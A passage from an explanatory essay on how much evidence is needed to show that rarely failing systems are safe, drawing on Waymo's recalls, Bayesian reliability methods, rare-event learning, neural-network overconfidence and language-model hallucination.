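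Direct evidence of a large reduction in fatal crashes might not need billions of miles. If the true rate is 80% below the RAND benchmark, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 80% chance of success, with up to two fatal crashes allowed. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. The formula behind the 11 billion figure gives only 177 million miles under the same assumption, which must be wrong, because even a record with no deaths takes 275 million. The formula relies on a normal approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises its use for low crash numbers, and Kalra and Paddock recommend it only when more than 30 failures are expected.

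### School buses, floods and a power cut

Crash statistics don't include a car that drives past a stopped school bus unless it hits something. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars did this. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

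The first known case was on 22 September, and by 14 November Waymo knew of 12 resulting police citations. The fleet was driving 2 million miles a week at the time, so this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. A recall is a formal defect notice, and the remedy can be a software update that the company has already installed. The miles driven before the September release could not have revealed the fault, because that release introduced it.

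NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a single media report. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet had driven over 100 million miles. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began a review of Waymo's fix, because most of the incidents known to the agency had happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, when the cars would have met few school buses.

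The flooded-road recall began with one event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Although the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, the car slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. On the day of the event, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. This reduces the number of flooded roads the cars meet but doesn't improve how they handle one. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

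That month Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The report also mentions cars that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. An outage, like a storm, affects many cars at once, so the resulting failures may count as only one independent observation.

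### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars began driving on California's freeways in November 2025. The first closure incidents in the recall record happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs marking closed ramps and into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

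The recall filing gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software meant to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and give remote staff more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

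The 13 incursions happened on only three days, so they may represent as few as three independent events. Three such days in a little over five weeks is about one every 13 days. Even if that rate were known exactly, Waymo would need about another five weeks of comparable freeway driving without an incursion to show at 95% confidence that the fix had reduced it. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the software, so its confidence in the fix must have come mainly from other kinds of tests.

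The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo told NHTSA of 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes since 1 October, according to the Reuters report *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, published by Boursorama. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The same day Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but on 9 November three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

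California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the department complained that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers nearly 4,500 vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the recall. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand and follows a collision on 8 May. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

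### How the overall record can stay good

Between 1 October and 9 November the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles at the June pace, so the 11 incidents come to about one per 2 million miles. None of them caused a collision or injury. The crash comparison covers only surface streets, so any collisions in these incidents would not have affected it.

Suppose the comparison did include freeways, and one in every 100 such incidents caused a serious injury. That would add about 0.005 serious crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.011, compared with a human rate of 0.21. The cars would still have 93% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or about 72% fewer if one incident in ten caused a serious injury. The crash rate, like average accuracy, can therefore stay excellent while the cars repeatedly endanger road workers.

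California's order fits the evidence fairly well in that it keeps the cars off freeways, where the failures occurred, and lets them continue on surface streets, where their crash figures have been good.

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a Waymo statement that described the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stressed that the closed-lane incidents caused no injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It is hard to accept that 11 incidents in 40 days were isolated when they followed 13 in the spring and a recall meant to prevent more.

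Waymo makes a better argument when it defends the cars' abilities in general. It says their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if they could not handle many of the difficult situations that human drivers face. This is convincing for situations the fleet meets regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because mistakes would soon show up as injuries. It is much less convincing for closed freeway lanes, which the cars can enter many times without a crash. Waymo judges whether the cars are safe enough before each software release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. It does not claim that its crash statistics establish that the cars are safe enough.

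## How far can prior knowledge make up for missing observations?

Bayesian statistics can numerically combine operating data with the other evidence in a safety case like Waymo's. An assessor first chooses a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is without the operating data. The assessor then applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the plausibility of each rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, form the posterior distribution.

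For a failure rate p, the most convenient prior is the beta distribution, with a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹,

where the assessor chooses the positive numbers a and b. A record of r failures in n cases has a probability proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + n − r in place of b. Its mean is the probability that the next case fails:

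(a + r) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect on this probability as a + b imaginary earlier cases, a of them failures.

### The rule of succession

If a and b are both 1, the prior is uniform, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability that the next case fails is then (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century.

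After n clean cases, the next case is clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the one after that is clean with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product of m such fractions nearly everything cancels, so the probability that the next m cases are all clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is just above one half. However long a system has run without a failure, someone who started with a uniform prior should give it about an even chance of running that long again without one. The operator with three million clean cases would have a 45% chance of no failure in the next ten years. For a 95% chance, the clean record has to be 19 times as long as the period ahead, which here means 190 years.

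Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, prefer predicting how likely a system is to operate without failure to putting an upper bound on its failure rate. They argue that a reactor's operator cannot learn from a 99% bound how likely the protection system is to complete its working life without failing.

### One record, three priors

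The uniform prior gives a probability of 99.9% to failure rates above 1 in 1,000, so it is less neutral than it may look. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, a beta distribution with a and b both equal to one half, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. Another way to express ignorance is to treat every power of ten as equally plausible over a range such as 1 in a billion to 1. After three million clean cases, the three priors give these results.

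| Prior | 95% upper bound, per million | Chance that the rate is below 1 in 10 million | Chance of no failure in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 26% | 45% |
| Jeffreys | 0.64 | 56% | 67% |
| Powers of ten equally plausible | 0.30 | 83% | 85% |

After a hundred failures, the choice of prior would make little difference, because the data would outweigh it. With few or no failures, the shape of the prior near zero strongly affects the answer, and an assessor rarely has evidence about that shape.

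### Ultra-high reliability

The gap between data and claims is widest for systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their interest in the problem began with requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

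Two 1993 papers examined whether anything could replace that testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers remove faults. They also considered calculations based on a system's structure and arguments based on good engineering practice. Each method has limits, and combining them can support a stronger claim than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a combination does not establish ultra-high dependability for complex software.

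Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and also examined redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails in one hour out of 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Checking one version's failure rate takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 34 copies can complete in a year. But the two versions may fail on the same difficult inputs. Checking that joint failures are as rare as independence implies would take tens of billions of hours, so the assumption of independence is as hard to test as the original claim.

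These arguments are about evidence, and a program may well be that reliable even if no one can show it. Anyone who claims that it is has to hold a strong belief before testing begins, and the problem is then how to use that belief without exaggerating it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% confident that a failure rate is below some limit, but is unlikely to have good reasons for specifying a whole prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can justify. It then uses the least favourable conclusion from all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

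The method goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, and can say nothing more. The least favourable prior then gives a 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 1% probability to a system that always fails. Under this prior, the probability that the system fails on the next case is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1%. This is about a thousand times the expert's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

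The same issue arose when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the reactor's protection software with enough confidence. Regulators accepted a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Bishop and colleagues point out that it was never clear how confident anyone was in either figure, or what to do about the remaining doubt.

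Operating data makes the least favourable prior less extreme, because a record without failures rules out a system that always fails. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits RAND's question of how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers.

The assessor first states a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, here a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also states a belief that the rate cannot be below a floor, here one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is.

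The least favourable prior is the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is at most p. It must put probability θ on rates between the floor and ε, and it puts all of θ at ε because, of these rates, ε makes a clean record least probable. The remaining 1 − θ must lie above ε. The least favourable prior puts it just above p, because lower rates would make the claim true and a long clean record is stronger evidence against higher rates.

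Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim after n clean miles:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With p set to the human rate, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the engineering goal has been met needs 69 million fatality-free miles to become 95% confident in the claim, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure was 275 million.

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the record only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 64 million clean miles. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. One who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which the record must multiply by 171.

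No number of clean miles can justify a claim below ε, because the assessor has said nothing about how likely such rates are.

After a single death, the same method requires 1.56 billion miles in total, compared with 69 million for a clean record and 435 million for the Clopper-Pearson bound with one failure. The total rises because the least favourable prior now moves θ to the floor, where a death is least probable, so the death counts heavily against the possibility that the car is safe. If the floor were one death in 10¹¹ miles instead of 10¹⁵, the total would be about 710 million, so allowing for the possibility that a car is almost perfect increases the miles needed after a death.

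### Testing again after a repair

Engineers who find a fault in a safety-critical system normally repair it before they continue testing. Littlewood and Wright studied this practice for a reactor protection system that needed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands, established with 99% confidence. A demand is an occasion on which the system must shut the reactor down. With a uniform prior, reaching that confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

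After a failure and a repair, a regulator might treat the system as new and require the same test again. This ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it can be less conservative than it seems. Littlewood and Wright calculate that a system with one failure needs 6,635 demands in total. If it fails on demand 1,000, it needs 5,635 more, so repeating the original test of 4,602 demands is too lenient. If it fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more. Repeating the original test is stricter only when the failure comes after demand 2,033.

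A requirement based on prediction is stricter. Suppose the system must have about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. The first test again takes 4,602 demands without a failure, but a single failure raises the total to 9,229. Even a system that fails on the last demand of the first test must then complete 4,627 more. Littlewood and Wright favour this rule because a failure always makes the next test longer.

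They don't count the repair as an improvement, because the fault may have contributed very little to the failure rate. But their model leaves out the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault, so even the stricter rule may be too lenient.

### What kind of failure was it?

Incomplete records can make an assessment too optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions. An error-free run raises the assessor's confidence in some weaker claim to 95%, and then the monitor makes an error.

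If the log records only that an error occurred, then by this calculation a further clean run should restore the 95% confidence. If the log identifies the error as a false alarm and the assessor has set a floor only for the total error rate, confidence can fall to zero and stay there however many clean decisions follow. That floor still allows for a good monitor that never raises false alarms and whose rare errors are all missed hazards. Under the least favourable prior, one false alarm then proves that the monitor is not good.

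For records without types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value. With only the weaker belief, the lowest value is zero after a single failure.

Hardly anyone believes that a learned monitor never raises false alarms, so this result mainly shows how much an unstated belief can matter. An assessor who can justify a separate floor for each type of error avoids the permanent loss. Benchmark tests could help justify these floors, because even the best pedestrian detectors produce both false alarms and misses. Even then, recovery can take about a thousand times as many clean decisions as it would in a calculation that doesn't distinguish types of error.

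### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop this assumption and add a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals the failure rate, cases are independent. If λ is 1, every case has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of never failing, however many cases it handles. They find that ignoring dependence between cases can make assessments extremely optimistic.

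In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023), an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. If this assessor also gives a 1% probability to failures being positively correlated, the paper's formula gives the following confidence in the claim.

| Clean cases | Confidence |
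|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 55,000 | 97.5% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a million independent cases would produce ten failures on average, so a record with no failures is very improbable. Such a record would be much more likely if the cases were perfectly correlated. In practice, the cases might be correlated because they are all easy or because the test equipment misses failures.

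A few failures can prevent this decline. Perfect correlation would make every outcome the same, so a mix of failures and successes rules it out. Confidence can then approach 100% as clean cases accumulate, but this takes many more of them, and it doesn't happen if the assessor began with a strong enough belief in correlation.

The decline in confidence also depends on the least favourable prior, which assumes that every good system has a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000. If the assessor were instead 75% confident that the system had no faults, confidence would keep rising towards 98.7%. An assessor who sees a suspiciously good record should therefore check the test before doubting the system.

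### Enlarging exposure in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, make the more modest claim that a system will get through a limited next period without a mishap. The assessor states only the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The worst case is then a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next period.

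If an assessor's prior probability of no fault is 90% and the record is clean, there is at least a 94% chance that the next period will also be clean, even if it is five times as long as the record. The chance is lowest for a fault that has a 69% probability of staying hidden during the record but only 16% during the next period. A prior of 82% is enough for at least a 95% chance if the next period is as long as the record, and a prior of 50% is enough if it is a fifth as long.

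With a fleet of constant size, two clean months can therefore cover the other ten months of a pilot year, a sixfold increase in total exposure. If the fleet grows at a constant rate from zero, total exposure grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its initial value after only √6, or about 2.45, times the clean period. One clean year therefore covers about the next year and a half.

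The operator in the running example could begin with 5,000 cases and make each new stage five times as long as everything before it. Total exposure would grow sixfold at each stage and pass six million cases after four more stages. Each new stage would have at least a 94% chance of being clean, given that the earlier ones were. But after the first 5,000 cases, the lower bound on the chance that all four later stages will be clean is only about 90%, hardly more than the assessor's initial belief. Staging helps because a common fault is likely to appear while few people are exposed to it.

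In this model, a single mishap destroys confidence in the fleet's safety. That is reasonable early on, but after enough miles even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents. The model also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, which rules out updates like the one that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, unless the developer can show that they do no harm.

### Does the prior do all the work?

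In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor who starts with 80% confidence needs 144 million clean miles, one who starts with 90% needs 69 million, and one who starts with 95% needs none. This gives a developer who wants to avoid testing an incentive to start with high confidence.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the prior can rest on evidence about design and verification. A car can have a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that stops the car when the main software makes a mistake, and engineers can verify this subsystem by established methods. To set the prior, the assessor can look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults over long use, and then lower the figure somewhat to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad add formal methods for questioning experts, which make the experts' judgements easier to audit.

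Prior knowledge can replace many missing observations for simple systems with moderate requirements. With 90% prior confidence that a system meets a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles, the formula requires about 830 miles without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, instead of nearly 3,000. Prior knowledge helps much less with deaths on public roads, because the prior is hard to justify. By the rule of succession, eight successes among eight similar systems would justify a prior of 90%. But showing at 95% confidence that just one of them had met the goal of a hundredth of the human death rate would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues do not insist that anyone could justify a belief at that level.

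Bishop and colleagues doubt that many people would believe such a strong prior, especially for functions based on machine learning. They consider a nearly fault-free safety monitor plausible for vehicles in a factory or mine, but not for cars in ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations can be too complex for simple rules. Even expensive verification missed serious faults in the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start on each flight, and in the control system of the first Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

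Prior knowledge is more useful when engineers can test it directly. Suppose they are 90% confident that the operator's system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flooded roads. After 36 encounters without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference then lowers the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 8% to 2.2%. Justifying that 90% from a uniform prior would take about 2,300 runs without a failure on a flooded test track, which a test team could complete in months. The operator would wait more than 600 years to encounter that many floods on the road. The claim would then depend on how closely the track resembles a real flooded road.

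## Why do learned systems fail on cases they have seldom or never seen?

Developers can use a flooded test track to collect training examples as well as test results, and they need such examples because ordinary data teaches a system little about rare situations. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current learned systems, is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of cases and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move the parameters to reduce the average error fastest. It then moves them a small step in that direction.

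### Rare cases have little influence on training

If flooded roads occur once in 100,000 cases, a training batch of 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of containing one. Flooded roads also have little effect on the average penalty. Training usually penalizes a classifier by −ln q for each case, where q is the score it gives the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a score of only 0.1% on every flooded road incurs a penalty of 6.9 each time, but this adds just 0.00007 to the average over all cases. Raising the score on ordinary cases from 99.0% to 99.1% lowers the average by 0.001, about 15 times as much as eliminating the penalty on flooded roads.

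Liu and Feng call the resulting difficulty the "curse of rarity", and they prove a theorem comparing two estimates of the gradient made from the same cases. The first averages the gradient over all the cases. The second does the same but sets the gradient of every ordinary case to zero. If ordinary cases contribute nothing to the gradient on average, both estimates are correct on average. If individual gradients are also about as large on ordinary cases as on rare ones, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/p times that of the second, where p is the probability of the rare class. For flooded roads, this means at least 100,000 times the variance, or about 316 times the standard error.

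The second condition holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once a model handles ordinary cases well, their gradients should shrink and so should the noise. Leaving out the ordinary cases also doesn't add examples of floods. Developers can train the model repeatedly on the few recorded floods, but it may then learn those particular floods and little about others. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods of rebalancing usually cope with classes up to about 1,000 times rarer than the common ones, while the ratio for safety-critical objects on the road often exceeds a million.

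Liu and Feng point out in their earlier preprint that a driving system has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on the difference between manoeuvres that avoid a crash and those that don't. Crashes and near misses both become rarer as the system gets safer.

Much simpler models are also less reliable when events are few. Logistic regression estimates the probability p of an event by writing its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a weighted sum of measured quantities, such as rainfall and the slope of a road. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars and epidemics. Their corrections changed some estimated risks by as much as the effects other researchers had reported.

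A model with no predictors shows where the bias comes from. Suppose records contain four events on average. If one contains two, the estimated log-odds falls by 0.69, but if it contains six, the estimate rises by only 0.41. When the expected number of events is k, the estimated log-odds is too low by roughly 1/(2k) on average. That makes the odds about 12% too low for four events and 1.4% too low for 36.

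The number of cases does not appear in this formula. This supports Paul Allison's argument, in a blog post about King and Zeng's article, that the problem is having few events, whatever their share of the data. He suggests penalised likelihood, which adds a correction to the fitting procedure and needs almost no extra computation, whatever the sample size. In the model with no predictors, the correction amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to the record, so the estimated probability is never zero. The bias is usually smaller than the chance error, though. With four events, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 50%, which no correction to the formula can remove.

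### High scores far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a large family of neural networks, give high scores to classes they have learned little about. A ReLU network consists of weighted sums and units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged.

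Suppose a driverless car uses such a network to tell cars from lorries by their length x in metres, and the training data consists of vehicles between 4 and 12 metres long. The network computes a number for each class, and the lorry's number minus the car's is

d = max(0, x − 6) − 2.

The score for "lorry" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the score for "car" is the remainder.

| Length | d | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
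| 4 m | −2 | Car, 88% |
| 8 m | 0 | Even, 50% |
| 12 m | 4 | Lorry, 98% |
| 20 m | 12 | Lorry, 99.9994% |
| 30 m | 22 | Lorry, 99.99999997% |

A 30-metre object on the road may well be a fallen tree, but the network gives it a far higher "lorry" score than any real lorry in its training data.

The general proof follows the same steps. Each unit changes its behaviour at one boundary, so the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers moves along a ray and eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the difference between any two classes' outputs changes at a constant rate, and the score of the class whose output grows fastest approaches 1. The theorem excludes regions where two classes have identical slopes, like the one below 6 metres in the example. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable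 that a normally trained network has identical slopes in all the outer regions.

Dividing d by a constant, a common way to recalibrate scores, only moves the high scores further out. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because it assumes inputs can grow without limit and pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues could still construct meaningless images with high scores.

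To remedy this, they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same score on them. To make this more effective, they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest score and trained on that version. This lowered the scores on noise and on unrelated photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed about the same.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) instead treats the weights in the last layer as uncertain and averages the score over plausible values. Suppose that in the example the slope of d beyond 6 metres is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a very long object, every positive slope gives "lorry" a score near 1 and every negative slope gives it a score near 0. The average therefore settles at the probability that the slope is positive,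 97.7%, which is below 1 but still far above even odds. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) identified this shortcoming and made the uncertainty grow faster with distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score dominates far from the data.

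These four methods deal with inputs extremely far from the training data, but most dangerous cases are closer to it. A flooded road, for example, looks much like a wet one. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods, not including these four, on photographs of unfamiliar objects. Even the best missed most of the objects that resembled familiar ones.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on a small group

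Near the training data, developers can check scores against outcomes, but a system that is calibrated on average can still give a score of 99% on every flooded road and fail on all of them. Suppose flooded roads are about one case in 100,000, and the system gives every other case a score of 99% too. If it is right in 99.001% of those other cases, scores that are 0.001 percentage points too low there offset scores that are 99 points too high on flooded roads. In general, if a group makes up a share w of all cases and its scores are too high by g, scores that are too low by wg/(1 − w) on the rest can balance the error.

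The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases into bands by score, compares the average score with the accuracy in each band, and averages the differences. In this example every case falls in the same band, so the measured error is zero. Even if flooded roads had a separate band, that band would add only 0.001 percentage points to the average.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that if all statements form one group, a model can be calibrated while giving every statement the same probability. Requiring the model to be calibrated within smaller groups forces its probabilities closer to the true ones. But each group then needs its own data, and it would take about 82 years to collect the 299 failure-free encounters that would support a score of 99% on flooded roads.

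Disproving the 99% figure can be much quicker than confirming it. A system that handled 99% of flooded roads correctly would have only a 0.06% chance of failing on two or more of its first four. Small groups are therefore worth checking separately, even with very few cases, because a few failures can reveal a gross error.

### Facts that appear once

Language models have especially many small groups, because almost every fact about an obscure person or place is one. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that pretraining alone makes models tend to hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements, about certain kinds of facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating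 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The result concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts; birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. This share matters because, by the Good-Turing estimate, it indicates how much of the source consists of facts missing from the training data. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for people it has no information about roughly as often as the source does, and it will usually be wrong because only one of 365 dates is correct.

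The proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels statements true or false. Suppose half the test statements are true and half are random errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The proof shows that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For birthdays missing from the training data, the classifier can do little better than guess. Its error rate is therefore close to 50%, so nearly all the birthdays the model produces for these people will be false.

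For arbitrary facts, the full theorem gives a lower bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

false statements ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20%, E at 364 and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the bound is 19% minus δ. With a million examples it falls to 7.7% minus δ, and with 100,000 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. The bound is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because E is 1. Where the correction terms are small, the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model whose rate of false statements is close to s.

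δ measures a weaker form of calibration than the usual one. It is the difference between how often the model and the training data produce statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold 1/E. If the two frequencies differed, multiplying the probabilities of all such statements by a constant would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining rewards such improvements, so it should make δ small. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested how the three quantities are related, and Kalai and colleagues regard its results as largely confirming the theory.

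### How far the result reaches

The theorem does not prove that language models will always make things up, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never makes a false statement. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. Kalai and colleagues accept that a good assistant should be miscalibrated in this way.

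But giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework a model will very probably produce falsehoods if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where someone who has learned the rules can produce any number of true statements that nobody has written before.

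The theorem also does not explain why models invent books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear many times in the training data, in reference lists, on web pages and in CVs, so few of them should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles compared with a database. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a related explanation, that a system storing a large set of facts in too little space must sometimes mistake a falsehood for one of those facts, even if it saw all of them during training. This seems the more promising explanation for invented references, and it implies that how often a fact appeared in training will not always predict whether a model gets it right.

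### When a model should decline to answer

Most tests discourage abstention, which means saying "I don't know." If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests of language models and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose telling the model how it will be scored. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

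Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions in an experiment that tested a simple check. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
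| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

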